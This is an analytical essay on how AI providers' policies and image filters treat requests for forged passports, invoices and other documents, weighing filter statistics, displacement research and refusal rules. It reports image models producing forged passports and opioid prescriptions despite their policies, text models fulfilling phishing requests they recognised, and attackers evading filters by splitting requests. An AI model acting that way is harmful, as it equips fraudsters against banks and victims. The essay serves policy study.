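| Google | Impersonating an individual without disclosure, in order to deceive | Purpose | Whether the content speaks for a named person, but not whether the user means to deceive |

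Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks policy changes. OpenAI's updated policy takes effect on 20 November, but the changes listed in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) don't affect the fraud clause. Google last modified its policy in December 2024, before the current generation of image models.

A filter applying Anthropic's document clause to the passport for Daniel Marsh has to establish little more than that it is realistic and completed. A passport made for a film doesn't violate OpenAI's or Google's fraud clauses, because nobody is committing fraud. But both companies also prohibit illegal activity, and producing a false identification document can be a crime in the United States even if nobody intends to cheat anyone. They could therefore justify blocking the film passport, though a film-maker who had read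 only the fraud clause wouldn't expect it.

The invoice is harder to classify. It might count as a financial record under Anthropic's policy, but it is falsified only if the user has no right to issue it, so even the artifact clause depends on whether the user is authorised. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, which gives guidance on a tool that can act for the user online, more explicitly prohibits impersonating people or organisations "without consent or legal right". That correctly distinguishes the courier's accounts clerk from an outsider, but which of them is asking can't be determined from the invoice. Google's impersonation clause covers individuals and doesn't mention companies, so Google would have to treat a false courier invoice as fraud or deception.

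Only the purpose clauses apply to the payment reminder, and its text doesn't reveal the purpose. The clauses still give a provider grounds to act when other evidence turns up. OpenAI banned accounts tied to scam networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, lists using generated content in a fraud as a violation. That use happens outside Google's product, so Google will often need someone else to report it.

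#### Exceptions for honest users

Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions cover most people who need realistic documents, including film crews and teachers. But a fraudster can claim to be making a film, and Google doesn't explain in the policy how it would check the claim.

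OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, after considering their proposed use and safeguards. A bank that trains document examiners could apply, but a student who needs one prop for a short film probably wouldn't.

Anthropic's rule on impersonation permits clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but its section on fraud has no such exception. A prop passport is therefore allowed only if "falsified" implies an intention to deceive, and Anthropic doesn't define the word. Authorised phishing simulations raise a similar problem, because the fraud section prohibits phishing and the exception for authorised security work is in the section on computer systems. Anthropic offers verified users adjusted safeguards in some fields, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

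Filters can also be stricter than the policies behind them. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

### When the purpose is unclear

Usage policies tell people what they may do, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI updated the spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as conversations with teenagers and false premises, not fraud.

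OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's intent, what they will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI therefore gives its models specific guidance for some situations, so that similar requests get similar answers. Anthropic takes much the same position when it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message.

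The "Assume best intentions" section of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention the heavy regulation, but it shouldn't insist that the user justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, a model asked for a payment reminder should write it without demanding proof of the debt.

Assuming good intentions has limits. Neither users nor developers can override the Spec's hard rules, which include avoiding behaviour that could violate laws. The intent is clear when a user says the debt is invented, but a user who only asks for a completed passport hasn't stated any intent, so the model has to decide whether the document itself is reason enough to refuse.

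Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in March 2025 that the company was moving its image policy away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm. A blanket refusal is easy to apply because the filter only has to recognise a kind of picture, whereas preventing harm requires somebody to predict how people will use a particular picture.

Jang's approach suits receipts, which many people want for harmless reasons, including the financial literacy lessons OpenAI cited that spring. It makes less difference for passports, because a provider that considers likely harm will still conclude that a realistic one is usually risky. The difficult cases fall between receipts and passports, where the harm depends on authority or on a recipient the provider never sees.

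The written rules also don't show exactly what the filters do. OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions and that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. ChatGPT refused to copy a New Jersey driving licence for Axios in 2025, although OpenAI's public fraud clause doesn't mention licences.

### Three checks on an image

OpenAI explains its image filters in system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's risks and safety tests. For Images 2.0, released in April 2026, and Images 2.5, released that September, it describes three checks, which happen in this order:

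1. The prompt check examines the request before it reaches the image model. Images 2.0 used safety classifiers for this, while Images 2.5 uses a large language model. If the request appears to violate policy, the system refuses it and generates nothing.
2. The input check examines the text and any uploaded pictures that the user wants the image model to work from. A separate safety model, which can interpret both words and images, does this and can stop the generation.
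3. The output check uses the same safety model to examine the finished picture before the user sees it. If the picture violates policy, the system withholds it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes analysing uploaded images and prompts together to find malicious edits. This matters for cases like the altered payslip, where a genuine payslip and a request to change a 2 to a 3 are each harmless alone but suspicious together.

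The output check should be enough for a passport, even if the prompt was vague. It adds much less for the courier's invoice, because the invoice doesn't show who is asking for it. None of the three checks can show what the user will type onto a blank payslip the next day.

### How many violating images the filters catch

#### Images 2.0

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of forbidden images, such as sexual and violent ones. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images violated its policy. It then measured how many of those the prompt and image checks caught. The model has a standard mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

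| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

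The prompt check was useful even though the image check caught more. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating images, and the prompt check caught 60 of those.

Users of thinking mode would have received about the same share of violating images, even though comparing 96.1% with 87.5% alone makes that mode look worse. OpenAI trained it to turn many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so the filters had fewer violating images to catch. Those that remained may also have been harder to recognise. Thinking mode has more images because the same prompts were run more than once.

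#### Images 2.5

OpenAI used a different measure for Images 2.5, the share of all adversarial prompts that ended with the user receiving a violating image. It tested two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0.

| Violating images that reached the user | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing" | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

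Forged documents fit most naturally under wrongdoing, the category in which both new versions did worst. The filters stopped 78% of the wrongdoing prompts that Sunburst didn't turn into a safe image, compared with 95% across all categories.

These results don't show that Images 2.5 is worse than its predecessor at stopping wrongdoing. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of violating images that reached users. The wrongdoing percentages could have come from a test with as few as 245 prompts, in which seven violating images got past Sunburst's filters and six got past those of Images 2.0. In a test that size, a measured rate of 2.86% would be compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 5.8%.

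The choice of test also affects the measured failure rate. In April, about 0.9% of adversarial prompts produced an uncaught violating image from Images 2.0, but the rate in the September comparison was 1.64%. Different prompts, graders or filter settings could explain the difference, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

Neither card gives a separate result for forged documents. The wrongdoing category could include many other things, and a filter might stop nearly every forged passport but few forged receipts without the total showing the difference. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a newer model on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it. The September figures therefore no longer describe OpenAI's latest image model.

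#### The missing figures on honest requests

The April and September tests used only prompts designed to cause violations, so they can't show how often the filters block honest users. That rate matters because the harm from wrongful refusals grows with the number of people using the system. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its image models. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently audited this figure. If the figure is right and the filters wrongly blocked one honest request in 1,000, they would stop about 3 million harmless images a week.

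OpenAI could reduce the 2.86% by making its filters stricter. An outsider can't tell whether that would be worthwhile, because the refusal formula depends on how many honest users the filters turn away for each fraud they stop. Outsiders don't have the rate of wrongful blocks. The adversarial tests don't supply the number of frauds, and OpenAI warns that they don't represent ordinary use.

### A reporter's hundred forgeries

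About a week after OpenAI released Images 2.0, a reporter for The Atlantic tested what it would forge. *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) says the reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images "with little effort", including passports, driving licences, prescriptions for opioids, doctor's notes, tax forms, invoices, receipts and bank alerts.

The fakes varied in quality. The handwriting on the prescriptions looked as if someone had written it on a tablet, and the map on a fake Uber receipt showed a car crossing water where there was no bridge. A shop receipt had the right total but the wrong state tax. The reporter didn't expect the driving licence to fool airport security, but thought a photo of it might satisfy a hotel receptionist.

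OpenAI said, as it had in 2025, that it wanted to give users creative freedom while enforcing its usage policies. It also pointed to its layers of protection and the metadata in its images. Google's tools also produced fake documents, though the reporter found that ChatGPT made better ones. A Google spokesperson said its tools "continually get better" at enforcing their restrictions. Chase, whose cheques and transfer alerts the reporter had imitated, called for stronger safeguards across the industry, including at AI companies.

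The Atlantic concluded that OpenAI's protections were clearly not working very well. Its test measured something different from the one in which the system stopped more than 96% of violating images, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The Atlantic reported a count without saying how many requests ChatGPT refused, so readers can't calculate its reporter's success rate and compare it with the rate OpenAI reported. The reporter also concentrated on documents and screenshots, while OpenAI's total combined them with subjects such as sex and extremism, which its filters may recognise more easily.

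The reporter and OpenAI also defined failure differently. The reporter judged whether an image was fraudulent by what someone could do with it. OpenAI counted policy violations, and says it now relies less on checking images against a list of forbidden categories and more on judging the risk of real harm. The magazine could therefore count a fake restaurant receipt as a forgery while OpenAI counted it as a safe image.

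These differences appear large, based on a rough calculation. In September, 2.45% of the wrongdoing prompts got a violating image past the filters for Images 2.0. At that rate, the reporter would have needed about 4,100 attempts to make 100 forgeries, which would take considerable effort. Either the filters were much weaker against documents than against wrongdoing in general, or OpenAI wouldn't have counted many of these documents as violations, or both.

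The second explanation is plausible for the receipts, but much less so for the passports. If the output check let a passport through, the failure was not due to missing information about the user. The text models that recognised phishing requests but fulfilled them anyway failed in a similar way.

The reporter made the images of false documents for journalism and committed no fraud, so a rule that mentions only purpose wouldn't prohibit them. But the filter had no way to detect that purpose, so the result is still evidence that a fraudster could have obtained the same passport.

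An independent count of successes and refusals for each kind of document would settle much of this. But OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing," so researchers would need the company's approval to run such a count without breaking its policy.

### What provenance marks add

After an image has passed the filters, the provider can still mark it as AI-made. OpenAI and Google use two kinds of provenance marks. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, and OpenAI's follows an industry standard called C2PA. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that software can detect but people can't see. OpenAI described the watermark in Images 2.0 as imperceptible and robust, and it adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID with Images 2.5.

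Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. Metadata can disappear without anyone trying to remove it, because many websites strip it from uploaded pictures and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the displayed image, but The Next Web notes that watermarks vary in how well they survive changes to an image. OpenAI uses both for this reason and says there is no single solution.

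Marks help only if somebody checks for them. The Atlantic's reporter found that Google's SynthID detector was quite effective at identifying images from Google's models, but doubted that most people would run every picture through it. A bank could check every upload automatically, but a hotel receptionist or a frightened person on the phone with someone posing as a police officer probably won't run a check.

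A mark showing AI generation, like any other sign of it, is strong evidence of fraud on a passport photo in a bank application but weak evidence on a plumber's invoice. Even a genuine passport could carry a mark if its owner had used an AI editor to cover the number before sending it to a landlord, so the landlord would need to know what the editor had changed.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that AI made 10% of the fraudulent passport photos a bank receives and almost none of the honest ones. If 60% of the AI-made photos still have a detectable mark, the bank will find one on 6% of the fraudulent photos. The other 94% will have no mark, like nearly all the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.94, so finding no mark lowers the odds that a photo is fraudulent by only about 6%.

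Marks can also help the provider after a fraud. OpenAI has internal tools to help assess whether its products made a particular image. If a bank or the police send it a forged passport with a surviving watermark, the company can learn that its filters failed to block it. This doesn't work for a forged email, because these marks are only for images.

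## Where fraudsters go when forgeries are blocked

When a filter blocks a forged passport, the person who asked for it may give up or find another way to commit the fraud. Switching to another tool, artifact or target is called displacement. How often displacement happens and how much harm follows determine the prevented share *u*, which the earlier examples assumed.

### Three ways to move

Suppose a fraudster wants to open a bank account in the name of Daniel Marsh, and a chatbot refuses to make the passport.

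| Move | What the fraudster might do next | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| To another tool | Try a different chatbot, run an open model, or fill in a template with an image editor | The bank receives much the same forgery |
| To another artifact | Submit a photo of a stolen, genuine passport, or write messages that persuade someone else to open the account | The bank faces a different kind of deception |
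| To another target | Try a company with weaker checks | Somebody else loses the money |

The AI provider has most reason to care about fraudsters switching to another tool. If an equally good tool is easy to find, the provider's refusals inconvenience honest users and protect nobody. The provider also has reason to care about fraudsters switching to another artifact if it would supply the replacement. A fraudster who can't get a forged passport from a chatbot may ask the same chatbot to translate messages to a victim, and those requests are much harder to recognise as fraud. The provider usually doesn't find out when a fraudster moves to another target.

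A fraudster's move to another tool changes little for society, because the same victim receives a similar forgery. A move to another artifact or target matters more, because it can change who gets hurt and how badly. A provider that counts only the passports it has refused to make would record all three moves as successes.

### Calculating the prevented share

Let *d* be the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere. Let *r* be the average harm of a moved attempt, relative to the average harm the blocked attempts would have done.

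Suppose a provider blocks 100 attempts, each with an expected harm of *H*. Without the refusals, the total harm would have been 100*H*. After them, 100*d* attempts continue and each does *rH* of harm, which makes 100*drH*. The refusals therefore prevent 100*H* − 100*drH*. Dividing by the original 100*H* gives:

**u = 1 − d·r**

Three invented cases show the range:

| Share that moves (*d*) | Relative harm (*r*) | Harm left from every 100 units | Prevented share (*u*) |
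|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 108 | −0.08 |

In the first case, 40 of every 100 fraudsters give up and the others use something half as harmful, perhaps because it fools fewer victims. In the second, 80 find an equivalent forgery. In the third, nearly all of them switch to something worse, so blocking increases total harm by 8%. For example, they might switch from opening accounts in false names to persuading pensioners to empty their bank accounts.

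When *u* is negative, refusing does more harm than complying, however likely the request is to be fraudulent.

Small differences in *d* can also matter. The branded invoices in the earlier example were worth refusing only if *u* was above 0.19. If *r* is 1, *d* has to be below 0.81, so the provider would need to know whether 80% or 82% of refused fraudsters find another way.

Blocked fraudsters may move to different alternatives or give up. If half of them find an equivalent tool, a fifth switch to messages that do half as much harm, and the rest give up, *d·r* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6, and *u* is 0.4. Delay can also lower *r*, because someone who needs a day to make a forgery that used to take a minute may attempt fewer frauds.

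### Forgeries that are hard to replace

A bank that demands identification won't accept a friendly email instead, so the fraudster needs an image of an identity document, and each way of getting one has its own difficulty. A stolen passport shows another person's face, so the fraudster must also defeat the selfie match. Forging a document with a template and an image editor takes some skill. An expenses clerk who insists on a receipt creates a similar but much smaller obstacle.

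Another way around the bank's check is to buy an account that has already passed it. Business Standard reports that Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found people trading verified bank and cryptocurrency accounts on platforms such as Telegram. Somebody still had to pass the check for each account, so the trade doesn't remove the need for forged or stolen documents, but it lets specialists do that work for everyone else. A fraudster who would have forged a passport for free with a chatbot may also be unwilling to pay for an account.

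Fraudsters can do without a fake badge like those in the Romanian phone frauds much more easily, because the victim has no rule that requires one. If the victim would have paid without seeing a badge, the caller can drop it and *r* stays close to 1.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly to learn whether crime moves to the next street when police or property owners protect one place. The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), examined evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit without trying to change the offender. Refusing to make a forged passport is one such measure.

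Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 looked for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that the measure didn't protect. Many checked for several kinds of movement. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, gives the results:

| What might change | Number of checks | Checks that found displacement | Checks that found diffusion |
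|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The bottom row is good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable. But displacement and diffusion are nearly equal there only because it includes moves between places, which made up almost half of the checks. A fraudster who changes chatbots isn't moving to another place. Without the first row, which covers those moves, researchers found displacement in 28% of the checks and diffusion in 17%.

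These percentages count the checks that found some displacement, not the offenders who moved, so none of them is a value for *d*. A project that displaced 5% of burglars could count the same as one that displaced 90%. Two reviewers decided whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the size of the displacement with the reduction in crime, which is more useful for the formula. On average, displacement to other places was smaller than the reduction, so *d·r* was below 1 and *u* was positive.

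Later reviews also concentrated on places. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of policing in particular areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot. The findings of both reviews broadly support the conclusion that benefits spread to neighbouring areas at least as often as crime does. But the research organisation 3ie rates its confidence in the review by Bowers and colleagues as low, and neither review measures what happens when a criminal loses a tool.

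The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Researchers can also miss these switches if they don't measure the new crime. If they compared only burglary and car theft, they would count a burglar who had become an online fraudster as someone who had given up crime.

The guide's closest example to document forgery is cheque fraud in Sweden. New identification procedures greatly reduced it, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to any of a range of other crimes. This supports the idea that a required document can be a real obstacle, although the case predates image generators and most online payment fraud.

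#### Who moves and who gives up

According to the guide, people who offend for money, especially career criminals, are also more likely to find another opportunity than people who offend casually. Even so, only 43% of the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed for a study published in 1984 said they would look for an alternative when something prevented an offence. That figure is closer to a value for *d*, but it relies on what burglars said about themselves, and switching targets is easier for a fraudster working online than for a burglar, who has to walk to the next house.

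If the most committed criminals are the ones who move, *d* alone will be misleading. Suppose a provider blocks 90 opportunists who would each have done £100 of harm and ten professionals who would each have done £1,000. The opportunists all give up, and the professionals all find another tool. Only 10% of the attempts move, but they account for £10,000 of the original £19,000 of harm, so the share of harm prevented is about 0.47. Assuming that moved attempts were as harmful as the average blocked one would have given 0.9.

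### How card fraud moved online

Payment cards provide official figures on what happened after a technical measure made one kind of forgery harder. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on a card and use the copy in a shop, but chips are much harder to counterfeit. In the United States, chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve report, give the fraud figures for the same two years:

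| Card fraud in the US | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote, such as online or by phone | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.08bn | $7.48bn |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). A chip doesn't stop someone from typing a stolen card number into a website, and other developed countries had already seen a shift to remote fraud after they introduced chips. Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, expected the same shift in the United States.

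The fraud rates allow a rough estimate of the prevented share. They imply that remote payments grew by about 11% in 2016 and in-person payments by about 3%, so some extra fraud was likely anyway. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud would have been about $3.79 billion and remote fraud about $3.77 billion. Actual in-person fraud was about $0.88 billion lower, and actual remote fraud was about $0.80 billion higher. If all the extra remote fraud was displacement, *d·r* was about 0.91 and chips prevented only about 9% of the harm they blocked.

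This is probably too pessimistic. In a separate survey of banks, the fraud rate for cards and cash machines had already risen by about a third between 2012 and 2015. If remote fraud would have kept growing without chips, less of the $0.80 billion was displacement, and if in-person fraud would have kept growing too, chips blocked more than $0.88 billion. Two years of totals can't settle this because they don't show how much fraud there would have been without chips.

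Blocking one route doesn't always send fraud to the obvious alternative. After the European Union began to require strong customer authentication, such as approval in a banking app, remote card fraud fell by 12% in 2021 and in-person card fraud also fell, by 6%, according to The Paypers' *European Central Bank reveals sharp decline in card fraud*.

Some fraudsters may instead have turned to customers. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) says that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate people into making payments themselves. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which the EBA wrote with the European Central Bank, attributes more than half of the value of fraudulent bank transfers to such manipulation. Total payment fraud rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, but remained about 0.002% of the value of all payments.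 The two bodies advise caution about trends because their data cover only three years.

Measuring a block's effect over a short period can make it look more effective than it is. In Britain, Which? says that online security checks briefly deterred card fraudsters, but that remote card fraud reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, up 13% in a year. Losses rose 3%, to £423.5 million, according to Computer Weekly, so the average loss per case fell by about 9%. Either more fraudsters were getting through or the same ones were trying more often.

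Changes in British scams that rely on persuasion look even more like a switch between artifacts. In 2025, losses from invoice scams and from impersonation of chief executives and other organisations fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls partly to prevention and customer education, and sees the contrast as evidence that criminals change their tactics. But the totals don't show that the same criminals switched scams. Romance scammers may have expanded while invoice fraudsters gave up or moved abroad.

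### Forged documents and deepfakes in Entrust's data

A company that checks identity documents for many businesses can watch several kinds of attack at once. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* covers September 2025 to August 2026 and compares it with earlier years:

- The document fraud rate fell by 19%, from 3.1% to 2.5%.
- Deepfake detections rose by 165%.
- Physical counterfeits made up 61.1% of document fraud.
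- Reports of social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a real customer or employee, rose by 520%.

The company's explanation is displacement. As document and biometric checks improve, it says, attackers turn to the people who use them.

Some attackers don't forge anything. Entrust says a significant share of the material in injection attacks is genuine photos, videos and documents, though it gives no figure. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* points out that a photo can be authentic even when the person submitting it has no right to use it. An AI provider's filters can't affect these attacks, because the attackers don't ask a model to make an image.

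We would expect all of this if fraudsters were leaving simple forgeries for other methods, but also if Entrust had improved its deepfake detector, gained customers that attract more deepfakes, or started asking customers to report social engineering more often. A detection count leaves out every fake that got through, so if criminals became better at making documents, the measured document fraud rate could fall while the true rate stayed the same. Entrust also sells protection against the threats it describes as growing.

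The physical share of document fraud rose from 46.7% to 61.1% in a year, mostly because digital forgery, the altering of document images, declined. Multiplying each share by that year's overall rate of document fraud shows that physical counterfeits rose only from about 1.45% to 1.53%, while digital forgeries fell from about 1.08% to 0.71%. Few digital forgers therefore seem to have switched to printing counterfeits.

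People have misread the same series before. Digital forgeries jumped from 16.7% of document fraud in 2023 to 57.5% in 2024, and *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes*, an Entrust article (Koch, June 2025), described a shift from physical counterfeits to digital forgeries. The digital share then fell to 34.8% in 2025 and 28.4% in 2026. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering and Injection Attacks on the Rise* nevertheless presented the 2025 figure as an increase by comparing it with a three-year average of 29%. Swings this large make it hard to treat any one year as evidence of a lasting shift.

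Entrust's figures on targets are also mixed. Fraud rates at traditional banks fell by 81% between 2024 and 2026, while rates in government services rose to 3.7 times their earlier level. Fraudsters may have moved from well-protected banks to less protected public services. But the rate at cryptocurrency companies, which Entrust calls the most heavily targeted industry, also fell, from 9.5% to 5.8%. We would expect that rate to have risen if fraudsters had simply left the banks for the next most profitable target.

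Better evidence would come from tracking individual fraudsters after a rejection. Verification companies already see part of this. Koch describes attackers who submit variation after variation of the same document or face until one works. A company could count how many rejected attackers return with a different method, which would give a minimum for *d*, but it couldn't distinguish those who gave up from those who went to a competitor.

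### Which AI tools attackers choose

For an AI provider, *d* depends largely on how good the alternatives to its own model are. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes three ways attackers get AI tools. The most common is to misuse commercial services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Attackers often discuss running open models on their own machines, but those who have tried it complain about poor performance, errors and expensive hardware. Most of them have returned to commercial services. Services built for criminals, such as WormGPT, lost popularity after users found them technically weak.

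This suggests that open models are still an imperfect replacement, so refusals by commercial providers can inconvenience fraudsters. If every major provider refused a request, some fraudsters would probably give up and others would get worse results, which would lower both *d* and *r*.

The same research suggests that *d* is high when only one provider refuses, because attackers tend to choose the mainstream tool with the weakest safety rules. One ransomware group, The Gentlemen, preferred less restricted Chinese commercial services. Its members discussed running a model themselves but admitted they didn't know how.

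Suppose, using invented numbers, that when one provider refuses, 90% of fraudsters get an equally good forgery from a competitor. The share of harm prevented, *u*, is then 0.1. If all the major providers refuse, perhaps 60% of fraudsters continue, using tools that make their attempts 80% as harmful, and *u* rises to 0.52. With the earlier figures, a provider acting alone should produce the branded invoices, but the providers acting together should refuse them. Each provider could be right that its own refusal achieves little, even though their combined refusals would prevent about half of the harm.

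However, attackers' preference for commercial models doesn't prove that refusals work. Some attackers stay because they can get around the rules, for instance by splitting a request into smaller, innocent-looking steps. A fraudster who rephrases a request and gets the forged passport from the same chatbot has lost only a few minutes, and *r* is close to 1. Criminals also steal and resell AI accounts, which makes a ban less of an obstacle.

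Check Point's evidence also comes mainly from hacking, where attackers need a model that can write and correct complicated code. The gap between commercial and open models may be smaller for forged documents. Koch says that both kinds of model can produce realistic identity documents, and that forgers had already been able to combine online templates with Photoshop for years. There may be no gap for a polite email about new bank details.

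Skilled criminals have the most options. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that more advanced attackers combine commercial models with open or uncensored ones where commercial providers restrict them. A provider's refusals are therefore most likely to stop people who have no other tool and don't know how to set one up. If these people also do less harm than skilled criminals, the provider will prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the attempts.

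## Whether rules should target only the identifiable end

Given this evidence, an AI provider might adopt a narrow rule. It would refuse to make artifacts whose content identifies them as fraudulent, such as a realistic, completed passport, but wouldn't try to infer the purpose of an invoice or an email. It would still refuse anyone who openly asks for help with a fraud, because it wouldn't have to guess the purpose.

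### Reasons for a narrow rule

A narrow rule turns away few honest users. In the invented population of a million requests, refusing completed passports affects 400 of the 997,421 honest ones, or about one in 2,500. Some of those 400 users could use a document from an invented country instead. The provider could make special arrangements for the few studios and banks that need a real country's design, which would be impractical for everyone who sends invoices.

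People can also understand a rule against making specific documents before they make a request, and outsiders can check whether it works. When The Atlantic's reporter got ChatGPT to make fake passports, readers could see that the filters had failed. But showing that a provider was wrong to write a particular payment reminder would require investigating the debt. Some cases will be borderline, such as police badges and bank inspectors' passes, but the provider can publish a list of documents it won't make and debate additions one at a time.

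Another advantage is that the provider doesn't have to guess what kind of person is asking, because under a passport rule everyone gets the same answer. Models that infer intent may rely on vocabulary that honest and dishonest users share, as *Defensive Refusal Bias* found with requests about hacking. A fraud filter might similarly learn to flag clumsy English or requests for translation, which would penalise migrants who run honest businesses.

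Supporters can also cite legal precedent. American prosecutors don't have to prove an intent to defraud when someone produces a false identification document, and English law treats counterfeit banknotes in much the same way. However, this precedent supports only half of the narrow rule, because the same legislatures also prohibit fraud by ordinary letter, even though letters are hard to judge and investigators and courts must establish the intent. An AI provider has no courts, but it can close an account when evidence of fraud turns up later.

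### Where victims lose their money

The obvious objection is that much fraud doesn't require a forged passport. People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, and fraud accounted for 85% of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The table shows some of the FBI's categories, with shares and averages calculated from its totals.

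| Crime type | Complaints | Losses | Share of all losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65bn | 41.4% | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05bn | 14.6% | $123,000 |
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13bn | 10.2% | $44,700 |
| Confidence or romance | 23,159 | $929m | 4.5% | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798m | 3.8% | $24,600 |
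| Credit card or cheque | 18,774 | $283m | 1.4% | $15,100 |
| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | $216m | 1.0% | $1,100 |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $186m | 0.9% | $5,900 |

Investment and romance scams, which often rely on weeks of friendly conversation, account for about 46% of the losses. Identity theft, where we might expect to find most of the forged passports, accounts for less than 1%.

But these categories describe what happened to the victim, not which files the criminal used, and the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. An investment scam might begin with a friendly text, continue with a forged trading licence, and end with the money in an account opened with a forged passport. The victim sees the text and the licence, but only the bank or cryptocurrency exchange sees the passport. The FBI would record the whole loss under investment. An identity thief may need no forged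 document, only a stolen name and account number. So the 0.9% and 41.4% figures don't measure the harm done by forged identity documents and friendly messages, respectively.

The totals also leave out victims who never come forward, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that their number is unknown.

KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* says the bureau lists identification documents among the things scammers make with AI. But the bureau applies its "AI related" label to any complaint that mentions AI, so the label doesn't separate forged documents from other AI output. The bureau received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for 71% of those losses.

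One FBI case shows that a large fraud can work without a forged identity document, and a rule that covered only such documents would not have applied to it. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was completing a property deal received an email that appeared to come from the title company, which handles the transfer of ownership. The email gave instructions for paying more than $1.3 million into an account that belonged to the victim of another scam, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

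A supporter of the narrow rule can accept all this. The rule is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes, even if it doesn't stop most fraud. Refusing to write ordinary emails would cause far more harm than it prevented. The FBI's figures are a good reason to look for other ways to stop investment scams, but they don't justify supplying forged passports.

### Switching and false assurance

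Displacement, where fraudsters who are refused help find another way to commit fraud, is a stronger objection to broader rules than to the narrow one, because writing a plausible email unaided is easier than forging a passport. It defeats the narrow rule only if those fraudsters go on to do at least as much total harm as before. The evidence suggests this is possible but not usual.

A visible ban might also make people less careful. A hotel receptionist who hears that AI companies block forged passports may trust a photo of a passport more, even though the companies' filters miss some forgeries and forgers have other tools.

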